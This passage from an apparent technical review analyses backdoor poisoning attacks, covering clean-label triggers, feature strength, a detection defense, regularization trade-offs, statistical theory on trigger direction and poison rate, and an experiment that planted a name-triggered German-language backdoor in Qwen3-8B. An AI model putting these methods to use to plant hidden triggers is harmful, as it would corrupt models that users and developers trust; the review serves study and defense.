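Later studies reached similar results without altering the images beyond adding the trigger. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) put triggers on 10 percent of the target class in CIFAR-10 and found that attack success rates were higher when the chosen images were harder to learn. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the same explanation, that models learn the trigger on hard images because it lets them avoid a difficult classification. For text, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports that randomly chosen examples are sufficient when the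 attacker changes the labels, but that choosing examples more carefully improves clean-label attacks.

### Measuring feature strength with 100,000 models

Turner and colleagues compared whole attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues measured how much each additional poisoned example contributes. They define a feature φ as a function that is 1 when an input has some property and 0 otherwise. The output function g_φ(k) is the average output on examples with the feature, for models trained on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

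s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

The output is the margin, the score of the labeled class minus the highest score of any other class. By this definition, sky and grass are weak features, but a rare dog breed is a strong one, because the model's accuracy on that breed improves quickly with each added picture.

To estimate these quantities for the red square, the researchers trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset. The halves contained different numbers of poisoned images, so they could group the models by k. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with k, while the margin on clean images did not change. They measured each margin only on images left out of that model's training data, so memorizing individual images cannot explain the rise.

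Khaddaj and colleagues then ran eight attacks in 2023, each with its own set of 100,000 models. At a poison rate of 5 percent, the models' accuracy when every test image carried the trigger was as follows (a lower figure means a stronger backdoor):

| Attack at 5 percent | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|
| Changed labels, two different triggers | 10.7 and 12.9 percent |
| Correct labels, images altered as in Turner and colleagues | 41.9 percent |
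| Correct labels, images not altered | 71.7 percent |

Without the alteration, doubling the poison rate to 10 percent lowered the accuracy to 52.1 percent, but the backdoor was still weaker than with altered images at 5 percent. This order is expected from the gradient argument. But the comparison between changed and correct labels may not be fair, because Khaddaj and colleagues do not say whether their clean-label rates refer to the whole dataset or to the target class. If they refer to the class, the attacks with changed labels used ten times as many poisoned images.

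### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues built a defense on the assumption that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples. They argue that an effective backdoor raises the model's output on triggered images from low to high as triggered examples are added to the training set, so at some point the gain per example must be large. They also pasted hats onto correctly labeled pictures of cats and found that hats on other pictures then shifted a model's predictions toward "cat". A defense that looks for small artificial patches could miss such a trigger.

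To test the assumption, they fitted a linear approximation that predicts a model's output on each example from the set of examples the model was trained on. They used this to calculate how strongly the poisoned group affects the output on each example. They then measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 50 percent is chance. It was between 97.0 and 99.9 percent in seven of the eight settings. In the other, with changed labels at a poison rate of 5 percent, it was 60.9 percent.

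The networks in that setting learned the backdoor too well for the test. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough that adding another no longer changed the output, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30 percent instead raised the AUROC to 99.3 percent. The worked example behaves the same way, because the push on v fades once v exceeds w. An earlier 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* likewise found smaller gradients on poisoned images when there were more of them, and *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives a similar fading for very strong triggers.

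These results support the assumption, since a high AUROC shows that poisoned examples respond to one another far more than clean examples respond to them. But they do not fully establish it, because nobody can list every other feature in a photograph collection and check that each one is weaker than the trigger.

The defense uses no information about which examples are poisoned. It searches for a group of training examples that strongly raise the model's output on one another. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so Khaddaj and colleagues ran an approximate search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes and scored each example by how often it appeared in the results. These scores separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC between 74.4 and 95.5 percent. The researchers then removed the top-scoring 10 percent of the data (20 percent in the setting that had caused problems)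 and trained new models.

The new models classified between 83.1 and 85.1 percent of triggered images correctly, almost the same as their clean accuracy, and the attack success rate was below 4 percent in every setting. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An existing defense, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better in six settings and reduced clean accuracy less. It was less effective in the two settings with unaltered, correctly labeled images, where it classified 82.3 and 71.3 percent of triggered images correctly, compared with 84.0 and 84.7 percent for the new method. The new method also requires a lot of computation because it trains 100,000 models for each dataset, although these were small networks that took about 40 seconds each.

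### When more clean data strengthens a backdoor

In the worked example, clean examples affect the trigger weight only indirectly. Without them, the training set contains just the 100 relabeled negatives, and the model can fit every label by making w negative. It then learns to classify negative examples as positive with or without the trigger.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a small network that could already classify handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7, together with correctly labeled digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network mostly learned to link the label 7 to the digits 0 to 4 rather than to the patch. It called 83.5 percent of the digits 0 to 4 a 7 even without the patch, but only 9.8 percent of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 when they had the patch.

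Adding 9,000 correctly labeled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 raised the second figure to 60.5 percent, while the network classified at most 0.3 percent of the same test digits as a 7 when they had no patch. Adding 9,000 other digits instead lowered the second figure to 6.2 percent, so the extra examples raised it only when they contrasted with the poisoned ones.

The effect also appears in language models. Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated text written by a copy of itself that has the trait. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the trained model answered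 Michael in German 72 percent of the time and never answered other users in German. Training on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

The clean data again had to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned lists produced some German answers, but 400 produced none. Near this minimum, adding clean data weakened the backdoor, apparently because many of the small training batches then contained no poisoned example.

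To explain the results, Clarke and colleagues use ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The share of the trait that the model ties to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty holds back the weights for the task and the trigger. A name is a small part of the input, so c is much larger than a. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after the addition of 100,000 closely matching clean ones.

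The trigger's predictivity relative to other features explains much of this. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task both accompany the trait every time, and the model relies more on the task because it is more available. The clean lists lower the task's predictivity from 1 to about 0.05 but leave the name's at 1. An ordinary attack with changed labels already includes this contrast, because the dataset also contains horses without a red square that are labeled "horse".

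Other results from Clarke and colleagues do not fit this account. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data, even though the name and the task were then equally predictive. In the ridge model, L stays close to zero in that case, however many poisoned examples there are. The optimizer also mattered. On one mixture of poisoned and clean lists, the rate of German answers to Michael peaked at 88 to 98 percent with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, but stayed at zero with plain gradient descent. The name was equally predictive in both cases, although the runs with plain gradient descent may have trained too little.

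## A simple trigger makes the whole function more complex

A backdoored network has to do everything a clean network does and also make an exception when the trigger is present. It therefore computes a more complex function, even when the trigger is simple. It is not obvious why training would produce this function if it favors simple ones.

Manoj and Blum, who describe the result of an attack as "two classifiers in one", give an example where the extra complexity is easy to count. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier may switch its label only a limited number of times across that range. Each exception uses two switches, one to the attacker's label and one back, so a classifier with no switches to spare cannot learn a backdoor. They also prove more generally that a backdoor is possible only if the permitted functions have room for an exception on top of the correct classifier.

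But the clean function does not fit the poisoned training data. In the red-square dataset it gets about 450 labels wrong (about 50 of the 500 poisoned images actually show airplanes). To fit those labels, a network needs either a list of 450 exceptions or one rule about red squares. As a rough illustration, picking out 450 images from 50,000 takes about 3,700 bits, while specifying the square's position, size and color and its label takes about 50. Either way, the function becomes more complex than the clean one, but the trigger rule adds far less complexity than the list.

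A network could also keep the clean function and not fit the 450 labels. Whether it does depends on how much complexity an exception for them would add.

### The cost of an exception in a linear classifier

The size of the weights is a convenient measure of this added complexity, because many training methods penalize large weights. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x and assigns the target label when the result is positive. For an image of another class, the natural features give an output of −M, so M is the margin against the target label. The trigger adds a fixed pattern to the image, and its strength a is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Clean images have no component in the direction of the pattern.

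1. A weight v in the trigger's direction adds va to the output for triggered images and nothing to the output for clean ones.
2. For the target label to win by a margin of 1, va − M must be at least 1. The smallest sufficient weight is v = (M + 1)/a.
3. The new weight is at right angles to the old ones, so it simply adds its own square to the squared norm of the weights:

extra squared norm = (M + 1)²/a²

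If the trigger changes k pixel values by c each, then a² = kc². The table gives the added complexity for M = 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Trigger | Values changed (k) | Contrast (c) | Extra squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, grayscale | 9 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 6×6 patch, grayscale | 36 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 3×3 patch, three color channels | 27 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Faint overlay on a whole CIFAR image | 3,072 | 0.05 | 2.1 |

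Doubling either the contrast or the side length of a patch cuts the sum of squared weights the classifier needs to a quarter. A faint overlay can require as small a sum as a conspicuous patch because it changes so many values. The classifier needs a weight of 0.026 on each of the overlay's 3,072 values, compared with 0.89 on each of the nine values of the small gray patch. A linear classifier may therefore easily use a trigger that is hard for a person to see.

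The required trigger weight also depends on how strongly the natural features favor another class over the target. If they already favor the target by a margin of 1, as they can in clean-label poisoning, then M is −1 and the required weight is zero.

The assumption that clean images have no component in the trigger's direction is realistic for a patch in the dark corner of an MNIST digit, but less so for an overlay on a photograph. Ordinary images also vary somewhat in the overlay's direction, so the trigger weight disturbs the output for clean images. Statistical models of backdoors explicitly account for how much images vary in each direction. If training penalizes the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares, the extra penalty is (M + 1)/c, which is 8 for every patch in the table and 80 for the overlay. Enlarging the trigger then no longer reduces the penalty, and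 making it fainter increases the penalty. Deep networks also reuse filters across the image and combine them nonlinearly, so these figures do not apply directly to them.

A large norm is only an obstacle if training resists it. Suppose that training minimizes each example's shortfall below a margin of 1, summed over all examples, plus λ/2 times the squared norm. With the natural weights held fixed, each of m poisoned examples pushes v up by a, and the penalty pushes it down by λv. These balance at v = ma/λ, unless the poisoned examples reach their margin first. A triggered test image gets the target label when va exceeds M, so the backdoor works only if

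m > λM/a²

With λ = 100 and M = 3, it takes 134 poisoned examples for the classifier to learn the 3×3 gray patch as a trigger, and 34 for the 6×6 patch. With fewer, the classifier keeps the clean function and does not fit the poisoned labels.

Manoj and Blum prove a related limit. Let γ be the widest margin, measured as a distance, at which a linear classifier can separate the clean classes. Weights with a norm of 1/γ are just large enough to give every clean example an output of at least 1 in the right direction. If training keeps the norm at or below 1/γ and the trigger is no longer than γ, then with enough examples no classifier can fit both the clean and the poisoned data without loss. Such a trigger can shift the output by at most 1, but a perfect fit requires a shift from −1 to +1. The theorem does not rule out a partly successful backdoor.

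### When regularization blocks the backdoor

*Backdoor Learning Curves* examines the same trade-off in trained classifiers. For each classifier, the researchers minimized

clean loss + β × poisoned loss + λ × squared norm of the weights

and varied β from 0, where training ignores the poisoned data, to 1, where it counts fully. The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on triggered test images, scored against the attacker's labels, at each value of β. The backdoor learning slope measures how steeply this loss L falls at the start:

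θ = −(2/π) arctan(∂L/∂β), taken at β = 0

The slope lies between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means that the classifier hardly responds to the poisoned data, and a value near 1 means that it responds strongly even when that data has little weight. A steep curve does not mean that the classifier learns in few passes through the data, because β does not measure time.

The researchers tested linear support vector machines (which separate two classes by the widest possible gap), logistic and ridge classifiers, and support vector machines with curved boundaries. Each classifier had to separate one pair of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1, airplanes and frogs, or tench (a fish) and trucks, using 1,500 training images. The inputs were pixels for digits and, for photographs, features from a network already trained on other images. The triggers were patches of 3×3 to 16×16 pixels or, for the tench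 and trucks, a pattern over the whole image. Each class had its own trigger, because a single trigger cannot make a linear classifier both label 7s as 1s and label 1s as 7s.

The curves were steeper with weaker regularization, more poisoned data, or a larger or more visible trigger, which correspond to λ, m and a in the inequality above. At a poison rate of 10 percent, classifiers in one region of settings remained accurate on clean images but mostly failed to learn the backdoor. Stronger triggers shrank this region. For the curved classifiers, the best settings combined strong regularization with a smoother boundary.

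One sentence in the paper seems to contradict this by placing the region for linear classifiers among those with *low* regularization. The plots of accuracy against slope suggest the opposite. The backdoor fails at low slopes, where clean accuracy is still high, and strong regularization produces low slopes. The paper's discussion of these plots and its conclusion agree with that reading, so the sentence is almost certainly a slip. The researchers may have confused λ with its inverse, C, a common setting for support vector machines. Two figure captions contain a similar reversal, describing the classifier with the smaller λ as less complex.

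Other plots track the norm of the weights as β increases. The norm grew as linear classifiers learned the backdoor, and a poisoned support vector machine for digits had large weights in the corner where the trigger was. This is direct evidence that the exception makes the whole function more complex. The norm did not grow for the digits 5 and 2, where the clean classifier was already complex, or for the most flexible curved classifiers. But the plots do not test the formula (M + 1)²/a² itself, and the researchers did not make these measurements on deep networks, where the effect of a weight depends on its layer.

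They did measure how often the attack worked on two deep networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. Both had earlier training on other images, and the researchers then trained them further on ten classes of photographs, with the following results in percent:

| Network and number of passes | Attack success, 5 percent poisoned | Attack success, 15 percent poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5 percent poisoned |
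|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 passes | 41.6 | 88.0 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-18, 50 passes | 52.6 | 88.9 | 97.4 |
| ResNet-50, 10 passes | 72.0 | 94.4 | 97.8 |
| ResNet-50, 50 passes | 80.7 | 95.1 | 98.8 |

At a poison rate of 5 percent, the larger network learned the backdoor much better, and longer training also helped. But the same changes raised clean accuracy, and none of the reported results combines high clean accuracy with a failed backdoor. The slope, which the researchers estimated by comparing β = 0 with β = 0.01, was uninformative here because it was above 0.995 in every case, although attack success ranged from 42 to 95 percent. The evidence for a safe region therefore comes mainly from the simpler classifiers.

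*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) looked for such a region in deep networks. It measured the poison rate at which a backdoor reaches about half of its possible success, using an unusually easy trigger that covered 5 percent of the input. On CIFAR-10 this took about three poisoned images, or 0.006 percent of the training data. The study then searched for settings, such as learning rate and regularization strength, that made the trigger harder to learn but kept clean accuracy high. Across image and text tasks, the new settings raised the required amount of poisoned data by a factor of three to five and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

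This supports the view that the exception adds complexity of its own. In the CIFAR-10 search, the choice of optimizer affected clean accuracy much more than it affected the backdoor, so the two tasks do not simply become harder together. But a fivefold increase from three images is only 15, so this kind of regularization offers little protection against a very strong trigger.

### How separate the exception is

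In the linear calculation, the trigger rule is added without changing the clean task. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examines whether something similar happens in deep networks. It measures two properties across 14 attacks, mostly on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10.

Orthogonality is the angle between the average gradient on clean images and the average gradient on triggered images. At 90 degrees, a small training step on clean images leaves the loss on triggered images unchanged. Zhang and colleagues treat about 70 degrees as orthogonal in practice. To measure linearity, they took the neurons that respond most strongly to triggered images, added random noise to their inputs, and measured how well a linear function predicted the change in their outputs. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.

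| Attack | Trigger | Linearity | Angle in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.47 | 42 |
| BadNets | small patch | 0.99 | 79 |
| Blend | pattern blended into the image | 1.00 | 73 |
| WaNet | slight warping of the image | 0.82 | 65 |
| Composite | combination of natural features | 0.68 | 43 |

These values are from the end of training, when all four attacks succeeded on at least 94 percent of triggered images. For the patch and the blended pattern, the exception looks like a simple rule that is largely separate from the clean task. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on poisoned data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73 to 91 percent, but the patch still worked every time, so learning the clean task had not overwritten the trigger rule.

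Both measures have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues computed linearity only for the 3 percent of neurons that triggered images activated most, and a ReLU neuron is linear whenever it is active, so this selection biases the measure upward. The angle depends on the network as well as the attack. With the same patch, it was 60 degrees in a network with four convolutional layers and 76 degrees in one with eight. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function in the ResNet-18 lowered the angle from 79 to 47 degrees, yet the attack succeeded every time. A backdoor can therefore work without being nearly orthogonal to the clean task, as the composite attack also shows.

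The separation is weaker when the rule also depends on natural features. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to respond to the patch only on images of one class. Attack success remained between 92 and 96 percent, but the angle fell to about 50 degrees. Following this rule requires recognizing both the patch and the class, so the exception can no longer be independent of the clean task. Linearity stayed at 0.95 or higher, which suggests that a rule can look simple by one measure and still be entangled with the rest of the network.

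The order of learning helps resolve the original objection. After 10 passes through the data, the patch attack succeeded every time, while clean accuracy was 71 percent and later reached 94 percent. Early in training, the trigger has little evidence from natural features to outweigh. If M is still about zero, the 3×3 gray patch in the linear example requires 0.4 instead of 7.1. A network can therefore learn the trigger rule while its overall function is still simple, then strengthen the rule as the evidence from natural features grows.

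### A cheap addition

A backdoored function is more complex than the clean function, but simpler than the clean function with a long list of memorized exceptions. Training finds it when the reduction in error on the poisoned examples outweighs the complexity of the trigger rule. How easily a network learns a particular trigger therefore depends on how much complexity the rule adds, given everything else the network has to learn, and a simplicity score for the whole network is a poor guide to that.

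The amount of extra complexity depends on how it is measured. The easy trigger that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used covers about 154 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. If those values are random, describing the whole pattern takes about 1,200 bits, while identifying three exceptions among 50,000 images takes only 44. If the network favored the shorter description, it would have memorized the three images, but it learned the trigger. In the linear example, with M = 3 and a contrast of 0.5, a pattern of this size adds only 0.4 to the squared weight norm. A network might recognize the pattern from a few of its pixels, which would shorten the description, but the weight norm explains more directly why a large pattern can be easy to learn despite its long description.

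## How trigger direction, trigger strength and poison rate trade off in theory

An image with 3,072 pixel values is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Adding a fixed trigger moves that point in a fixed direction, by a distance equal to the trigger's strength. Clean images usually vary in that direction too, which the earlier linear calculation left out. Two mathematical models show how trigger strength, poison rate and this variation together determine whether a backdoor works.

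### Overlap between clean and triggered data

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derive error bounds that apply to many learning methods. Their model has two classes, 0 and 1. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds the same trigger η to it and labels it 0, whatever its class. The learner then estimates, for any input, the probability that the label is 1. On clean inputs the estimate should match the true probability, and on triggered inputs the attacker wants it to be 0. The two errors have these upper bounds:

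error on clean inputs ≤ E/(1 − ρ) + C·(h/(1 − ρ))^a

error on triggered inputs ≤ E/ρ + C·(h/ρ)^a

E is the model's error on new data from the same poisoned mixture, and it normally shrinks as the training set grows. h is the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. It reflects how much clean and triggered inputs overlap, and more data does not reduce it. The constants C and a depend on how the learner measures error. The bounds require the trigger to be long enough relative to the distance between the classes along its direction.

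Where clean and triggered inputs overlap, no model can tell them apart, so it has to compromise between their labels. A stronger trigger reduces the overlap, which lowers both bounds, but the poison rate affects them differently. At a rate of 1 percent, the first bound, for clean inputs, multiplies E by 1.01, and the second, for triggered inputs, multiplies it by 100. A rare trigger therefore hardly harms clean accuracy, but the guarantee for triggered inputs is weak. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) points out that with a single poisoned example, 1/ρ equals the size of the training set, so the second bound quickly becomes useless.

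### The direction in which clean data vary least

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the backdoored model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both stay within a constant factor of a clean model's error as the number of training examples grows. Peinemann and colleagues object that the constant can be very large, so an attack could count as successful even if the error on triggered inputs is high for any dataset of realistic size.

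With this definition, Wang and colleagues work out the case in which both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions of the same shape and the poison rate is fixed. They conclude that a trigger of a given length works best along the direction in which clean data vary least. Strictly, their proof finds the direction that minimizes the bounds, which need not be exactly the one that minimizes the errors. They then derive the length that a trigger in this direction needs:

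1. If clean data have variance σ in the trigger's direction, the overlap h shrinks roughly like e^(−‖η‖²/(32σ)), where ‖η‖ is the trigger's length.
2. The clean model's error shrinks like n^(−γ), where γ depends on the learning method.
3. The overlap is small enough if it is no larger than this error, which means that ‖η‖² must be at least 32σγ ln n.

A similar argument from a lower bound shows that the attack fails if ‖η‖² is less than about 2σγ ln n. The required squared length therefore grows like the logarithm of n, because the clean model improves as n increases and the poisoned model has to meet a stricter standard. This growth is slow. Going from 10,000 to a million examples raises ln n from 9.2 to 13.8, so the trigger has to be about 22 percent longer. The trigger's direction matters much more, since a direction with a hundredth of the variance allows a trigger a tenth as long.

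If clean data do not vary in some direction, the overlap is zero for a trigger of any length. Wang and colleagues prove that any nonzero trigger in such a direction succeeds, provided the learner's error falls as fast on poisoned data as on clean data. The dark corner of the MNIST digits is an example. Wang's team placed a 2×2 patch there with a pixel value of only 3 out of 255, and it reached an attack success rate of 91 percent at a poison rate of 5 percent.

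With a pixel value of 1, however, the rate was 72 percent and clean accuracy was 82 percent, while both were 99 percent at a value of 30. The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data and does not restrict the size of the weights. In the linear calculation with M = 3, the extra squared norm is about 289 for a pixel value of 30 and about 260,000 for a value of 1. A real network may not reach weights that large in ordinary training.

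### Evidence on direction

Wang and colleagues illustrated the principle with simulated points in two dimensions. The two classes had means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and each had a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. They poisoned 20 percent of 100 training points, using triggers of length 1, 3 or 5 at five different angles, and trained a classifier that averages the labels of nearby points. Longer triggers lowered both errors, and the error on triggered points was smallest for vertical triggers. A vertical trigger of length 3 moves a point by 4.2 standard deviations, while a horizontal one moves it by 1.7. The vertical direction is also perpendicular to the line between the class means, so the simulation cannot show which property mattered.

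A second figure compares four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18: the BadNets patch, the warping attack WaNet, Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend. For each dimension of the data, Wang and colleagues divided the attack's change by the standard deviation of that dimension. All the attacks except BadNets produced larger relative changes in dimensions with low variance, and Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that these attacks are more effective. This is weak evidence, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a change look larger wherever the variance is low, even if the attack changes every dimension equally. The figure also contains no success rates, and WaNet changes each image differently, whereas the theory assumes a constant trigger.

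*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* provides a better test. It trains a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes from automobiles, with 5 percent of the training data poisoned. It compares 20 triggers of equal length, each along a different axis of variation in the images, and averages 25 runs for each. The attack worked best along low-variance axes. In photographs, these are mostly fine pixel-level patterns, because natural images contain little high-frequency detail.

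The same work proves the principle for linear classifiers trained with squared error, when the number of pixels is comparable to the number of examples. The weight that the classifier gives to the trigger increases with

1/(λ + τs²)

where s² is the variance of clean data in the trigger's direction, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and τ is a constant that depends on the data and the penalty. Lower variance therefore helps the attacker only until τs² is small compared with λ. After that, the penalty is the main obstacle.

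### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

In the second model, Seddik and Seddik calculate the attack success rate instead of bounding the error. Clean data form two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The attacker takes a share π of one class, adds a trigger of length α in the direction v to each example, and relabels these examples as the other class. Because π is a share of only one class, π = 0.01 means that 0.5 percent of all training data is poisoned.

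Two quantities convert distances into standard deviations:

S² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v

S measures how well separated the classes are. The best possible clean accuracy is Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so S = 1.5 corresponds to 93.3 percent. If the trigger points along an axis of variation with standard deviation s, then T = 1/s, and A = αT is the trigger's length in standard deviations. The main results assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

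The classifier is a single neuron with a quadratic term:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of the model's output gives the predicted class. The vector u picks out one feature of the input, and β determines how strongly the neuron responds to the square of that feature. Seddik and Seddik compare two kinds of training. With frozen features, the network's internal features stay at their initial values, and training adjusts only how the network combines them. This corresponds to β = 0, which makes the model a linear classifier. With learned features, training fits u to the data, and they assume that u lines up with the trigger as closely as possible.

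A short calculation shows how the frozen version responds. Suppose that m of the n training examples are poisoned and that the output on them has to change by a certain amount to fit their labels. A larger weight on the trigger brings the output closer to this goal, but it also turns the random variation of all n examples in the trigger's direction into errors. The weight that minimizes the total squared error achieves this fraction of the required change:

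F = mα²/(mα² + ns²)

Since m/n is π/2, this equals e/(e + 2), where e = πA². Seddik and Seddik obtain the same fraction from their full solution when π is small. To keep F constant as π falls, α² must rise in proportion to 1/π, so the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2).

The quadratic term changes this relationship:

1. Without poisoned data, training sets β to zero, because the squared feature does not help to separate the clean classes.
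2. In a triggered example, the feature u·x is about A, so its square is about A². The poisoned examples therefore make a large squared feature a sign of the target label.
3. For small π and S = 1.5, training sets β to about −0.85πA². The neuron now contains a trigger detector.
4. On a triggered input, the detector changes the output by βA²/2, which is proportional to πA⁴.

The fraction is now F = q/(q + 4), where q = πA⁴, and the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4). Cutting the poison rate a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger about three times as strong, rather than ten times as with frozen features. Because the detector responds to a square, it would also respond to an input moved the same distance in the opposite direction.

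In both versions, the poison changes clean accuracy by an amount of order π², which is negligible at low poison rates. The first-order changes cancel because one clean class loses as much accuracy as the other gains.

The detector is a more complex function than the linear rule, but it works with a weaker trigger. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, learning the feature makes the trigger more available.

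### How strong the trigger has to be

When π is small, the attack success rate in both versions is

Φ(−S + F·(1 + 2S²)/S)

For S = 1.5, this rises from 6.7 percent, the rate at which the clean model already makes the mistake, to a ceiling of 98.5 percent. A success rate of 90 percent requires the expression in brackets to be 1.28, so F has to be (1.28 + 1.5)/3.67, or 0.759. This gives e = 6.29 for frozen features and q = 12.57 for learned ones. With T = 1, the required strengths are as follows:

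| Poisoned share of the source class | Frozen features | Learned features | Learned features, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 25.1 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.01 percent | 250.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

The last column uses the exact solution of Seddik and Seddik instead of the approximation for small π. At a poison rate of 1 percent, the exact solution gives a trigger of strength 6.0 a success rate of only about 80 percent, so the simple law somewhat overstates the advantage of learned features. At 0.01 percent the two agree closely, and frozen features require a trigger about 13 times as strong as learned features do.

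The required strength is also proportional to 1/T, so a weaker trigger suffices in directions where the data vary little, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. If the standard deviation in the trigger's direction were 0.1 instead of 1, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large. Seddik and Seddik twice state the opposite, that T is large and weak triggers suffice where the data vary a lot. This is a mistake, because T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v is larger where the variance is smaller. The proof by Wang and colleagues contains a similar slip. It states that the best direction minimizes an expression of this form, but the direction they choose maximizes it.

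Seddik and Seddik measured how closely a trained neuron lines up with the trigger by training u together with the other weights at a poison rate of 10 percent. The overlap between u and the trigger was 95 percent of the maximum when the trigger was 4 standard deviations long and 64 percent when it was 16. The π^(−1/4) law applies once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 32 percent at π = 0.01 and 10 percent at π = 0.0001. A random feature of an input with 3,072 values typically has an overlap of about 2 percent, so training has to move u toward the trigger's direction. They did not run this check at low poison rates, where that should be hardest.

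### What the image experiments cover

Seddik and Seddik also present curves for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For one pair of classes from each dataset, they estimated the means and the covariance, then drew 10,000 points from Gaussian distributions with those values instead of using the images themselves. The curves for required trigger strength had slopes close to −1/2 and −1/4 for poison rates between 1 and 36 percent. These results confirm the formulas on data that satisfy their main assumption, but they don't test whether that assumption suits photographs or whether the slopes persist at much lower poison rates.

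The paper places the trigger along the direction of highest variance to represent a stealthy attacker, although its own formula implies that this direction requires the strongest trigger. Some reported figures are also hard to reconcile with the theory. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 97 percent with learned features and 85 percent with frozen ones, but the theory predicts almost no difference.

Only one experiment goes beyond the single neuron. Seddik and Seddik trained a network on synthetic data and the three image datasets, once with nearly frozen features and once with learned ones. At every poison rate, the network with learned features needed a weaker trigger to reach success rates of 60 and 90 percent. This supports the claim that feature learning makes backdoors easier to plant, but Seddik and Seddik report no fitted slopes for the network and do not describe its architecture.

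### Strength in training and strength at test time

Both models assume that the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* holds the test trigger fixed and varies only the training trigger. For squared error, the weight on the trigger then has the form

Kα/(B + Dα²)

where K, B and D do not depend on α. The weight rises with α at first, reaches a peak and then falls. A weak training trigger has little effect on the classifier, but a very strong one lets it fit the poisoned labels with a small weight, and a small weight is not enough for the weaker test trigger. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the attack success rate likewise peaked at an intermediate training strength.

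For a small poison rate φ and a weak penalty on the weights, the peak is at about α = s/√φ, which is about 4.5 standard deviations at φ = 0.05. The frozen-feature law has the same dependence on variance and poison rate, although it comes from a separate analysis. Past the peak, poisoning more examples can lower the weight on the trigger, because the classifier already fits the poisoned examples easily.

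### Rare triggers in large datasets

Seddik and Seddik present their result as explaining why backdooring a language model takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents. Their law reduces the effect of rarity, but it does not imply a constant number. With S = 1.5, T = 1 and a fixed strength of 7.7, the exact formula gives a success rate of 90 percent at π = 0.01, 57 percent at π = 0.001 and 12 percent at π = 0.0001. If the number of poisoned examples stays the same while the dataset grows 10,000-fold, the trigger has to become 10 times as strong to stay equally effective, compared with 100 times if the features were frozen.

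Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as the poison rate approaches zero. Peinemann and colleagues take up this question and prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. Their guarantee for a linear classifier requires an example whose length exceeds

½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here R is the greatest length of any clean input, τ is an upper limit on the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the trigger and any clean input, and C sets how heavily training penalizes errors relative to large weights. The required length grows roughly in proportion to n. For 10,000 inputs of 3,072 values each, τ must be about 0.09 for a randomly chosen trigger direction to have a 99 percent chance of staying within the limit. The poisoned example would then have to be about 900 times as long as the longest clean input. This is a worst-case guarantee, and much shorter examples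 worked in the experiments. The trigger may also have to be stronger at test time than in training.

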